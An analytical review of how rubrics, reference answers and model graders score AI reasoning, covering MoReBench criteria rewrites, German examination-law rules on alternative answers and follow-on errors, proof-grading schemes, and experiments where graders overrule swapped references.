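The models in the original *MoReBench* study did worst at explaining how moral considerations fit together, and the paper concluded that they lacked skill in moral reasoning. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost points on a dilemma about an AI chess tutor because it did not say that students who think less for themselves would do worse in tournaments. But a good analysis could focus on the students' unequal access to the tutor and never mention tournament results.

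Zhu and Lazar argue that much of the shortfall comes from criteria like this one. They had 11 models write their own rubrics for the dilemmas, then used text similarity and a follow-up check by GPT-5.4 to pair human-written criteria with model-written ones that made much the same point. They scored the same responses on both criteria in each of 5,181 pairs. Responses met the human-written criterion 81.4% of the time and the model-written one 89.4% of the time.

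Some of this gap comes from wording that adds little. One expert asked whether a response "honestly" assesses if a small dormitory room is "suitable and humane" for a German shepherd. The model-written criterion was whether the response considers the dog's welfare and whether campus life suits it. Other differences are substantial. In a dilemma about retracting a scientific paper, the expert's criterion required the response to give the legal consequences and explain how they affect the reasoning. The model's required only that the response acknowledge the legal risks, which is easier because it involves no weighing. The gap was 4.0 points among the most similar pairs and 12.1 among the least similar, so differences in what the criteria require probably account for part of the overall 8 points.

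Zhu and Lazar then applied the benchmark's own generality rule to all 11,450 criteria for its 500 public dilemmas. GPT-5.4 flagged criteria that broke the rule and proposed rewrites, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced each rewrite. This changed 44% of the criteria and raised the score of every model.

| Score out of 100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 13 models | 70.9 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
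| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small model | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Rewritten criteria only, five models | 52.0–59.3 | 94.2–96.5 |
| Unchanged criteria only, same five models | 84.2–88.4 | 84.6–88.2 |

### Fairer or only easier?

The evidence that many criteria were too narrow is fairly good. Three models from different companies judged a sample of criteria, and all three found that the human-written ones broke the generality rule more often than those written by any of the 14 models compared. The scores of the philosophers' own essays are further evidence. These were strong arguments of about 500 words, but they averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1, which suggests that the rubrics contain more points than a good answer of that length can cover.

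The 44% figure is less certain because GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three judges. The three unanimously rejected only 24% of the human-written criteria. The judges were also all AI models, which may prefer the way AI models phrase things.

The size of the score increase is harder to interpret, because the rewritten criteria ended up easier than those that already followed the rule. The three stronger models in the five-model comparison averaged 96.3 on the rewritten criteria and 86.8 on the unchanged ones. If rewriting had only removed unfair obstacles, the two groups should have been about equally hard. About three-quarters of the gain on the rewritten criteria would remain if their scores had risen only to the level of the others. This estimate is crude, since the two groups need not be equally hard, but it suggests that the rewriting both removed unfair obstacles and made the rubric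 less demanding.

Some rewrites also break the other rules. One expert criterion concerned calming techniques for a user who might be having a panic attack or have taken contaminated drugs. The rewrite requires a response to recognise that the cause is uncertain and to weigh calming techniques "appropriately" against the chance of an emergency. This combines two points in one criterion and leaves the grader to decide what counts as appropriate.

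The rewrite did not erase a clear difference between GPT-5.4 and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model. Gemma scores 89.0 after the rewrite, but it had already scored within a point of GPT-5.4 under the original rubric. Both versions of the rubric probably give most of their credit for mentioning relevant considerations, which small models do well. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that this kind of rubric can't test whether a recommendation coheres with the argument for it.

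A fairer rubric should raise the scores of good answers that took a different approach without raising those of poor answers, whereas an easier rubric raises both. Zhu and Lazar rescored model responses, whose quality nobody had independently established, so rescoring the weak, middling and strong essays from the original study would be more informative. If the weak essays gained as much as the strong ones, the rewriting mostly made the rubric easier.

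A control like the one Aggarwal and Hu used for software tests would also help. GPT-5.4 could rewrite criteria that already follow the generality rule, to show how much rewriting alone raises scores.

Nagl proposes further checks, each with the expected result fixed in advance. An empty answer, an off-topic one and a copy of the question should score near zero. Padding should not raise the score, and a defensible alternative should keep its credit. An answer with a decisive reason removed should lose the credit for that reason. The last two checks are the most useful here, because a rubric that is too narrow marks down defensible alternatives, and one that is too loose gives credit for missing reasons.

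### Task-specific and generic criteria

A criterion can be written for one task and still allow more than one answer. For example, "Weighs the risk to Alex against the value of the data" applies only to the climbing dilemma, but a response can meet it whichever conclusion it reaches. Generic criteria such as "reasons logically" fit any task, but the grader has to decide what they mean each time.

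Nagl finds that task-specific content does the most to bring model graders closer to human ones on law exams. Some open models that graded German criminal-law answers without a rubric or model solution gave scores almost unrelated to the human grades. On four US law-school finals, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt. General criteria can work if something else supplies the task-specific content. On German case solutions, a grader with ten general criteria and a reference solution reached a correlation of 0.76 with the average of three human graders. Extra material does not always help, though. A grading scheme and a sample solution raised GPT-5's agreement with human graders on another set of German exams but lowered GPT-5.1's.

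These studies measure agreement with human graders, which does not by itself show that a rubric is fair. When a professor writes the rubric and assigns the grades, a model grader that follows the rubric will also reproduce the professor's preferences, including any bias against answers the professor would not have given. Nagl found no study that tested an automatic grader of legal answers on defensible alternatives.

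There is also evidence against using rubrics at all. In a study that Nagl cites, practising lawyers judged answers written at three levels of quality. When they compared answers in pairs, they recovered the intended order almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.91), but their rubric scores barely matched it (0.15). The researchers had prompted a model to write better or worse answers, so every aspect of quality moved together, which probably favours overall impressions. Graders who only state a preference also give no reasons that anyone could check for bias towards their own answer. I still expect a rubric to be the better tool for grading reasoning, but these results suggest that sensible criteria don't guarantee a trustworthy total score.

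### Expert-written and model-written criteria

Each item in one Chinese legal benchmark, including its rubric, took about three hours of expert time. Models can draft criteria in seconds. Averaged over the three judges, 81% of model-written criteria passed the generality rule, compared with 60% of human-written ones.

Choosing which criteria to include is harder, and a grader cannot apply one that the rubric lacks. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) concludes that models can generate enough candidate criteria but struggle to rank them. Zhu and Lazar's comparison is consistent with this. On 100 dilemmas, they counted 5,748 cases of a model-written criterion with no human counterpart and 2,542 of the reverse. Many of the extra model criteria were about the form of the argument, such as whether it connected the reasoning to the conclusion or presented both sides. The extra human criteria were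 more often about particular consequences.

One dilemma was whether a journalist should write a retrospective about a band whose singer faced credible misconduct allegations. Only the human rubric included the points that another journalist might write the piece anyway and that the rest of the band might be blameless, and only GPT-5.4's included the journalist's conflict of interest as a lifelong fan. All three points seem worth including in a rubric.

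Nagl reports that model-written rubrics have so far fallen short of expert ones, and that having a model elaborate on human-written criteria lowered agreement with human graders. Models are probably best used to propose criteria for an expert to choose from. Nagl suggests marking each criterion's source (the task, the model solution or the model's own assumption) so that the expert can see which ones need the most scrutiny.

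### When the grader changes the criterion

A well-worded criterion only helps if the grader follows it. Chehbouni and colleagues report that model graders often confuse separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a grader responds to the criterion. They took 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, had a model reverse the meaning of a criterion for each, and asked the grader to judge the same response again. A grader that followed the criterion would reverse its verdict. The grader did so for only 16.8% of responses from one model and 32.2% from another. They also kept the criterion fixed and had the grader judge one response written to satisfy it and one written to violate it. The verdicts differed in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

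The grader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and current graders probably do better. Some unchanged verdicts may also be correct, since a response that never mentions a dose fails both "gives the right dose" and "gives the wrong dose". Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the grader's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, and it did better than chance. That is weaker evidence, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

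Vague criteria make it hard to detect when a grader substitutes its own answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that an LLM grader must settle on one meaning of an ambiguous criterion, and its score then appears to follow from the rubric even when it depends on the grader's own values.

Graders can also read a rubric too literally. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that model graders came closest to human graders where the rubric described something visible in the text. They did worse where its meaning depended on a convention the human graders knew, such as judging essays by English learners against other learners' essays. Rao and Callison-Burch cannot tell whether the cause was literal reading or another habit the models shared, such as reluctance to give top marks. Either way, stating the convention in the criterion takes little effort.

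*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a grader's verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria it scores at the same time, even though the response stays the same. Scoring one criterion at a time, as *MoReBench* does, avoids this but takes about 23 queries per response.

People differ over criteria too. Pan and colleagues used a dataset in which several people scored the same pairs of responses, both on individual criteria and overall. When a person's own criterion scores favored one response, that person preferred the other overall only 0.6% of the time. When the researchers substituted other people's criterion scores, the figure rose to 28.8%. These raters seem to have disagreed much more about whether a response met a criterion than about how to combine the scores. Before grading begins, a rubric's author can have two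 people apply each criterion to the same few responses, then reword the criteria on which they differ.

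## Crediting other routes and errors carried forward

A carefully worded rubric can still reject sound work if its criteria are the steps of one particular solution. *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (Chen, Chow and colleagues, 2025) includes such a rubric for an exercise that asks students to prove that a system is linear. In a linear system, adding two inputs adds their outputs (additivity), and scaling an input scales its output (homogeneity). The rubric has five yes-or-no criteria worth a mark each, including one for proving additivity and one for proving homogeneity. A student can also prove both at once by showing that any weighted sum of two inputs gives the same weighted sum of their outputs. That proof is complete, but a literal grader would find no separate proof of either property and could take off two marks.

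The researchers applied 71 criteria like these to 50 submissions from an electrical engineering course, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, as the grader. In 92.5% of cases, its verdict matched the one that two human graders had agreed on. Valid methods that the criteria did not anticipate caused 13.2% of the grading mistakes. These mistakes make up only about 1% of all verdicts, but they all affect the few students who took another route. In a further 7.5% of the mistakes, the grader rejected an expression even though it acknowledged that the expression equalled the expected one.

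Model graders of proofs and legal answers have the same problem. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that a model grader sometimes compared a student's proof directly with the instructor's and gave it a lower mark if the approach differed significantly. Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other on solution quality in 87% of cases, while the model agreed with them in 67% and 63%, respectively. Other differences also contributed to this gap, such as the model's harsher penalties for real mistakes and its requirement that students write out steps the course let them skip. In BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions that Nagl helped create, the model grader worked from a reference solution and disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results the writer had reached by a different line of reasoning.

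### The rules in German examination law

German law has detailed rules for this problem because exams that control entry to a profession affect the constitutional freedom of occupation, and because candidates can challenge their marks in court. Nagl describes two relevant rules.

The first is the candidate's answer latitude (*Antwortspielraum*), which the Federal Constitutional Court set out in 1991. An examiner must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons. Courts fully review whether examiners have followed this rule, but defer much more to them on how persuasive or well organised an answer is. A defensible but weakly argued solution can therefore earn fewer points than a strong one. A grader of AI reasoning can likewise deduct no points for a defensible conclusion and base the score on the argument for it.

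The second rule concerns follow-on errors (*Folgefehler*), which are answers that are wrong only because the candidate built on an earlier decision. Suppose the staff-table question had a second part, asking what percentage of a staff of 100 had joined last year. The count for the calendar year is 14, but Response B gave 13, so it would answer 13%, which is wrong even though the division is right. An examiner using a rubric with one criterion for the count and another for the percentage would take marks off twice for one mistake, which German law forbids. The examiner still decides how much the mistake weighs.

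This rule does not change a grader's single verdict on support, because 13% does not follow from the facts of the task. It matters when a score is made up of points, or when someone uses the grades to find where the reasoning failed. A grader who reports two errors in this response has missed that the second step was sound.

### When one question decides whether another arises

Nagl gives a harder example, in which question A is worth 4 points and decides whether step B, worth 6, arises. Suppose A is whether two parties made a contract and B is whether the seller broke it. In the model solution there is a contract, so B arises. The table shows some possible answers, with invented marks for each part.

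| Candidate | A (of 4) | B (of 6) | Score out of 10 | Score if the total leaves out an absent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a contract, loses two points on B | 4 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| Defensibly denies a contract and stops | 4 | Does not arise | 40% | 100% |
| Wrongly denies a contract and stops | 1 | Absent because of the first error | 10% | 25% |
| Wrongly denies a contract, continues to B when the task requires it, and makes a new error there | 1 | 4 | 50% | 50% |

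The second candidate has done everything their position requires, since nobody can break a contract that doesn't exist. Marking out of 10 gives this candidate 40%, the same as someone who found a contract and then wrote nothing about the breach. Marking out of 4 gives full marks for less than half the work, and puts the second candidate ahead of the first, who argued A equally well and got most of B right.

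The third candidate wrongly denies that there was a contract, perhaps overlooking a signed acceptance. Leaving out B follows from that decision, so it isn't a separate error. But awarding B's six points would credit work on breach that the candidate hasn't done. Under the law, the examiner decides how heavily to count the wrong decision.

The fourth candidate has to write an auxiliary opinion (*Hilfsgutachten*), which continues to B even if the answer to A has made B unnecessary. The candidate loses three points in A for the mistake about the contract and none for it in B. A new mistake in B, such as misstating the rule on late delivery, loses another two points.

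Asking everyone for an auxiliary opinion would remove most of the difficulty, because the second candidate could then earn all 10 points. An AI benchmark designer could likewise ask for both branches. Where no auxiliary opinion is requested, Nagl recommends giving the defensible denial its own path through the rubric, with steps weighted for equal performance rather than equal length. The examiner must decide what total is comparable. Nagl offers no formula, and there probably isn't one, because someone has to judge whether a thorough argument against the contract is worth as much as a shorter argument for it plus an analysis of the breach.

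The rubric must also record why a step is missing. Nagl wants graders to distinguish "not met" from "not applicable", "uncertain" and a failed check. A grader who can only answer yes or no would write "no" for B in both the second and third rows, although only one of those candidates made a mistake.

Complete proofs of the same theorem all deserve full marks, whatever their length, so the problem of the total arises only when a proof is unfinished and the grader has to decide how far along its route it got.

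### Building several routes into the rubric

A rubric has to describe more than one route when valid routes have different steps, but when a dispute changes only the result, criteria that credit the argument whichever way it concludes are enough. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built ProofGrader, a model that scores competition proofs from 0 to 7. They had another model write a marking scheme for each problem from the available solutions. One of their prompts for writing these schemes calls for a separate chain of checkpoints for each legitimate approach. A proof earns its highest subtotal from any single chain, and points from different chains are not added together. However, the prompt requires only one chain to reach the full 7 points, so a scheme could meet this requirement and still cap a valid alternative at 5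 or 6.

If the routes differ at only one step, a single checkpoint can cover them. The scheme for a 2025 US olympiad problem about the roots of a polynomial gives 2 points for proving a particular lemma, which a student can do with either of two standard theorems. ProofGrader's instructions extend this idea to methods that the scheme doesn't list. The grader maps each step of an unfamiliar proof to the checkpoint with the same logical role, and does not deduct points for a step that the new method makes unnecessary. This is harder when a proof has no comparable lemma. A complete proof can still get all 7 points, but the scheme offers little help in scoring a half-finished one.

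Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) point out in *RefGrader* that a grader may be able to solve a problem one way and still be unable to judge progress along another. Using several reference solutions can reduce this difficulty. They collected solutions from an online mathematics forum and had a model group them by main idea. To grade a proof, the model finds the closest group and builds a 7-point rubric from that group's solution.

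On AI-written proofs from two 2025 olympiads, this method cut the average error from 2.32 points to 1.49. A version that awarded points for milestones, which are intermediate results that a proof can reach in different ways, cut it to 1.26. Giving the grader the closest solution without a rubric cut it only to 2.27, so most of the improvement came from the rubric. None of the versions tested built a rubric from one fixed solution, so the results do not show how much choosing the closest route helped.

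Additional reference solutions help a grader credit another route only if someone has thought of it. The benchmark in *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) compares each response with every listed solution and keeps the best score. Experts, with suggestions from language models, looked for correct, substantially different solutions and recorded a second for 72 of the 283 problems and a third for 14. Only one of the 30 mathematics problems has a second solution listed, and the experts probably missed others.

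Taking the highest score can also give flawed work too much credit. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) describes a system that grades with a fixed rubric and a flexible one, then keeps the higher score. This matched teaching assistants' marks more closely, because one rubric often gave too little credit to valid reasoning. But the final score is never lower than the flexible rubric's, so any flawed work that the flexible rubric passes will still pass.

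Nagl adds that a grader must not pick the best-scoring path out of an answer that contradicts itself. In the staff-table example, Response C states that it uses the calendar year and then answers 9. A grader with one reference solution for each reading could match C's stated reading to one solution and its number to the other, and find nothing wrong. The grader has to check the whole response against one solution at a time.

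### Strict and flexible instructions

Ma and colleagues tested whether graders should follow a marking scheme strictly or allow other valid methods. They compared the results with scores from human experts, whom they had told to treat the scheme as a detailed reference, not a rigid checklist.

| Grader | Average error, flexible | Average error, strict | Average over- or under-scoring, flexible | Average over- or under-scoring, strict |
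|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | +0.63 | +0.32 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | +0.76 | +0.40 |

The strongest grader, o3, did better with flexible instructions, and the other two did better with strict ones. Strict instructions seem to have helped the weaker models mainly by offsetting their tendency to grade too generously. They also made all three graders worse at ranking different proofs of the same problem, which better judgement should not do. All three are 2025 models, so if the pattern holds, current graders should be able to handle flexible instructions.

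Even with flexible instructions, a grader's accuracy depends heavily on how the scheme divides up the solution. When Ma and colleagues replaced the scheme the experts had used with a model-written one, o3's average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote it.

For *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) needed a cheap grader to train a small model to write proofs. They tried five prompts on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, and compared its grades with human ones on 438 proofs. A strict version of Ma and colleagues' prompt did best, with an average error of 1.21, against 1.43 for the flexible version. Qu and colleagues describe the strict prompt as rejecting solutions that deviate from the rubric.

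The prompt as printed is less consistent than that. It still tells the grader to map a different valid method to equivalent checkpoints, but also to "auto-penalize" any omitted rubric step. A nearly identical prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena evaluation project, reads "do not auto-penalize". The missing "do not" may be deliberate or a mistake. Either way, a grader that follows Qu and colleagues' version will mark down an alternative proof for skipping a step it didn't need.

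The average error is a poor measure of this kind of unfairness. The 438 proofs cover only 22 problems, and if few of the proofs take an unusual route, a prompt that produces unfair grades for those few can still have the lowest average error.

RefGrader's instructions contain a less obvious bias. When a proof follows the expected route, the grader can give partial credit for an unfinished step. In the rubric-writing prompt's example, completing two of the four parts of a 2-point step earns 1 point. But an unfinished step on an alternative route gets nothing, "even if the core insight is correct". This rule has some justification, since it is hard to tell whether an unfamiliar approach would have worked, but it means that two students who get equally far can receive different marks because only one took the expected route.

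RefGrader also requires that an alternative step not contradict key facts in the reference solution. This rule is safe in mathematics, where two correct proofs cannot contradict each other, but it would be wrong for the staff table, where a grader with 9 as its reference would reject 14.

### Counting one mistake twice

ProofGrader also shows how easily a grader can let one error affect the rest of the grade. On 435 AI-written proofs, its scores were more than a point too high for 10.8% and more than a point too low for 12.2%. To find out why, Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which at least two of the grader's five runs differed from the experts' score by two points or more.

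They found three patterns in the low scores. In the first, the grader penalised a single flaw twice, by withholding credit for several checkpoints and by applying a general deduction for a major error. One answer to a problem from the Putnam, a US undergraduate competition, analysed several cases correctly but ended with a wrong expression. Double penalties like this could reduce a partly correct solution to 0 out of 7. In the second pattern, the grader penalised mistakes in an attempt that the writer had abandoned before giving a valid proof. In the third, it treated a small slip, such as a mislabelled point in a diagram, as though everything after it were unproved.

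The marking schemes limited the grader to one deduction per proof, but that rule doesn't prevent the first kind of double counting, because a lost checkpoint doesn't count as a deduction. A better rule would allow only one of these two penalties for each error. If a proof has already lost the checkpoints that depend on an error, the grader should not also deduct for it.

Before awarding points, Mahdavi and colleagues' grader lists the later claims and main steps that rely on each error. With this list, it can deduct points for an error only once, and its instructions allow credit for correct steps that the error does not affect. It is less clear how far the exam rule should apply to steps that do depend on the error. In a proof, a valid inference from a false claim shows skill but does not prove its conclusion, so a grader could reasonably withhold those points if the score is supposed to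 measure how much of the theorem the writer has proved.

ProofGrader sometimes made the opposite mistake, giving high scores to proofs with a false central claim because their layout closely matched the marking scheme. The patterns Ma and colleagues list do not include rejecting a valid but unfamiliar method. That may be because the flexible instructions worked, or because few of the 50 proofs used such a method.

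### Routes that nobody foresaw

Nagl recommends that a model grader send any answer on an unforeseen route to a human examiner, however confident the model is, because confident mistakes are the most dangerous. The engineering graders also had to assess unexpected methods by hand. But this works only if the model detects that the route is new. A literal grader detects only that a criterion is unmet, which is another reason to let it answer "not applicable" or "uncertain".

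The examiner should form a view before seeing the model's grade, since second readers tend to move towards a grade they have already seen. Nagl also suggests that a rubric could reserve up to a tenth of its points for unforeseen but sound solutions, or for how well an answer weights the issues, and require a written reason for awarding them. If the new route exposes a defect in the rubric, the examiner should correct it and regrade every earlier answer on the changed criteria. Benchmark maintainers would likewise need to rescore the systems already tested, or later ones would have an advantage.

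Human review can take a lot of work. In one calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to review about 70% of the items before the results were as accurate as human grading. That figure covers every kind of doubtful answer, so reviewing only the unusual routes should take far less work.

Nobody knows how well current graders apply these rules to legal work. Nagl found no tests of automatic legal graders on either defensible alternatives or follow-on errors. The BenGER result suggests that alternative routes are a weak point, but it comes from comparing grades on ordinary answers. To test how graders handle follow-on errors, Nagl proposes changing an early decision in an answer, keeping the later steps consistent with it, and checking that the score changes only as much as the examiner's rule allows.

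## Giving the grader a reference answer it may disagree with

Several graders in the previous two sections worked from a reference answer that an expert or another model wrote in advance. An evaluator can also give the grader no reference, give it several, or have it answer the question itself and use that answer as the reference. A reference is meant to replace the grader's own view of the answer with a better one. This fails if the reference is wrong or leaves out other good answers, or if the grader ignores it.

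### Grading without a reference

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse model graders perform without a reference answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 business questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. People marked 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect, and five model graders then marked the same responses. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the human marks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

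| Reference GPT-4o had | Questions it could answer | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o graded little better than chance on questions it could not answer. Its agreement with people rose to 0.81 once it had the expert's answer, so its poor grading seems to have come from not knowing the answer rather than from those questions being harder to grade. With the expert's answer, even the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more often than GPT-4o did without it. These graders all date from 2024. Current models could answer far more of the questions unaided, so the problem probably now starts with harder questions.

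The study provides little evidence about defensible alternative answers, because the questions were meant to have unambiguous answers and Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of responses on which the human markers reached no clear verdict.

Graders without a reference also tend to be generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that scores from 12 model graders bunched near the top of the scale, because most responses look strong on their own. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 graders overestimated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points.

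### The grader's own answer as the reference

Lin and colleagues also had each grader answer the question first and then use its own answer as the reference. They wanted to know whether a model that solves a question also grades answers to it well. They correlated whether the grader solved each question with whether its verdict was right, controlling for whether the response was correct. Without that control, graders that pass too many responses would look accurate whenever the response is right.

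With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of grader and dataset and never above 0.5. With the grader's own answer as the reference, it rose above 0.5 in 22 of them. Lin and colleagues present this as an advantage because an evaluator could then choose a grader by its score on ordinary questions.

The correlation probably rose because this method makes every grader judge by its own answer, as the hidden solvers in the first section did, so its verdicts depend on how good its answers are. On MMLU Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, the method beat ordinary prompting only for graders that solved more than about half the questions. Lin and colleagues warn that a grader can penalise a correct response for not matching its own wrong answer. Krumdick and colleagues saw a similar effect when GPT-4o had to choose the correct response from two.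 On questions it could not answer correctly, its agreement with people fell from 0.30 with no reference to 0.16 with its own answer as the reference.

On a question with more than one defensible answer, such as the staff-table one, this method requires the grader to impose its own. It suits questions with one right answer that the grader can reliably find. Even then, it can encourage the grader to pass bad steps that lead to the right answer, which the next section covers.

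### One reference or several

Giving the grader a correct reference answer from an outside source works well on questions with one right answer. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models given a reference accurately graded even questions they had answered wrongly themselves.

A reference answer can make grading worse when many answers are good. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave model graders different material for checking the same outputs. On news summaries, a grader with the original article found errors much more precisely than one without it. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. With the reference summary but no article, the grader scored 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it scored when it saw only the summary it was judging (0.5 is chance). The most likely reason is that the grader treated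 harmless differences from the reference as errors.

Kumar and colleagues' results suggest giving the grader the source material when many answers would be acceptable. In one of their examples, a system with three retrieved passages answered that the passages did not give the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The grader found no fault with the answer until it saw the passages, one of which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Graders that cost 10 to 17 times as much did not make up for a missing source. The grader needs only the relevant part of the source. With the 11% closest to the claims, it still found 98% of the errors it could find with the full source. For the staff-table question, the source is the table, which supports both 9 and 14.

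Graders that use reference answers mostly err by being too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grader given official answers to legal questions rejected 15% of the answers that human raters accepted and passed about 3% of those they rejected. Some of the answers the grader rejected were accurate but less specific than the official one. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading 624 answers to factual questions against references produced 5 false acceptances and 66 false rejections. Incomplete references caused most of the false rejections.

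Adding references narrows these gaps, as the alternative solutions in the previous section did, but a list can still miss good answers. For 26 answers that human annotators judged correct but did not match the references, model graders with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while graders with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. The study concludes that a grader can trust a match but needs independent facts when the references are inconclusive.

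Some evaluators already work this way. For search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) first checks whether the answer exactly matches a listed one, and uses a model grader only if it doesn't. This saves work when only the final answer counts. A grader that judges reasoning can't stop at a match. Response C in the staff-table example gives the matching answer, 9, but contradicts its own reasoning.

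### The swapped-reference experiment

All of this assumes that the grader uses the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving graders references they had reason to think were wrong.

Each test item has a question, the original reference, a swapped reference, and two answers, one agreeing with each reference. The researchers pair each reference with each answer, making four cases. The grader gets a widely used prompt for marking an answer against a reference. The researchers define the right verdict by whether the answer agrees with the reference, even if the reference is false. The table shows the four cases for one of their questions, which asks what Iceland is made up of. The last two columns show how often two graders reached the right verdict in each kind of case on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the swapped references were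 plausible.

| Reference | Answer to grade | Right verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes (original) | Volcanoes | Correct | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Volcanoes (original) | Glaciers | Incorrect | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Glaciers (swapped) | Volcanoes | Incorrect | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| Glaciers (swapped) | Glaciers | Correct | 60.5% | 99.8% |

The researchers' measure is the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of reference. With *N* items, the grader gives 2*N* verdicts under each kind, so:

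- ACC(original) = right verdicts with the original references ÷ 2*N*
- ACC(swapped) = right verdicts with the swapped references ÷ 2*N*
- accuracy gap = ACC(original) − ACC(swapped)

A grader that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. In the table, GPT-4o averages 99.1% with the original references and 77.1% with the swapped ones, a gap of 22.0 points.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 13 model graders and four datasets of factual questions, with 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and 452 from FreshQA, which covers facts that may change. They swapped the reference answers in several ways. A plausible swap replaces the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. A random swap replaces him with an answer of the same type from another question, Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. Random swaps lowered accuracy more, and the table gives the accuracy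 gap they caused in six graders, in percentage points.

| Grader | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 |

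GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than chance, when the reference answers were swapped. It passed only 14.0% of the answers that matched the swapped reference, and about the same share of the true answers. It apparently required an answer to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge, so it rejected most answers when the two conflicted. The small Qwen reasoning model made the opposite mistake on the same questions. It passed 92.7% of the answers that matched the swapped reference and 76% of the true ones, seemingly accepting an answer that agreed with either.

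Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness is fundamental and persists in more capable models, but their results support a narrower claim. Larger models within a family did not do reliably better, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary one. The problem looks serious for older and smaller graders, which many projects still use because they are cheap, and minor for the strongest grader in the study.

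### Why graders overrule the reference

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the graders' own beliefs caused the failures. They took the questions on which a grader's answer differed from the original reference and used the grader's answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the accuracy gap almost disappeared, so the graders could follow the instructions when the swapped reference matched their own answers.

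The test also suggests, though the paper doesn't make this point, that ordinary disagreement isn't enough to make a grader abandon the reference. On these questions, the original reference contradicted the grader's own answer, yet the grader applied it about as accurately as a reference it agreed with. Models are probably less sure of their answers on questions where they differ from the benchmark, and more willing to defer to it.

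Other results also suggest that the grader's confidence matters. The gap was larger when the swapped-in answer was a famous person rather than an obscure one, as when Dwayne Johnson replaced John Hurt as the star of The Elephant Man. It was also larger for facts that never change than for those that change quickly. A grader of reasons may therefore follow a surprising reference on an obscure point but overrule an equally surprising one where it is confident.

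Prompting helped only a little. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference cut its gap on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1. Worked examples made almost no difference. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the gap for plausible swaps but raised it to 66.2 points for random swaps on SciQ. The researchers read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had explicitly overruled the reference. In one, the swapped reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the answer agreed. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer repeated the error, then marked the answer wrong.

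The experiment covers only short factual answers. Nobody knows how well the results carry over to worked solutions, where a grader could accept the reference's conclusion but reject one of its steps.

### Why GPT-5.2 did badly in another study

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, suggest that stronger models may make this problem worse. They tested six models on passages that agreed or conflicted with what each model believed. GPT-5.2, the strongest, had the steepest losses. When it had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible conflicting passage than with one that matched its beliefs.

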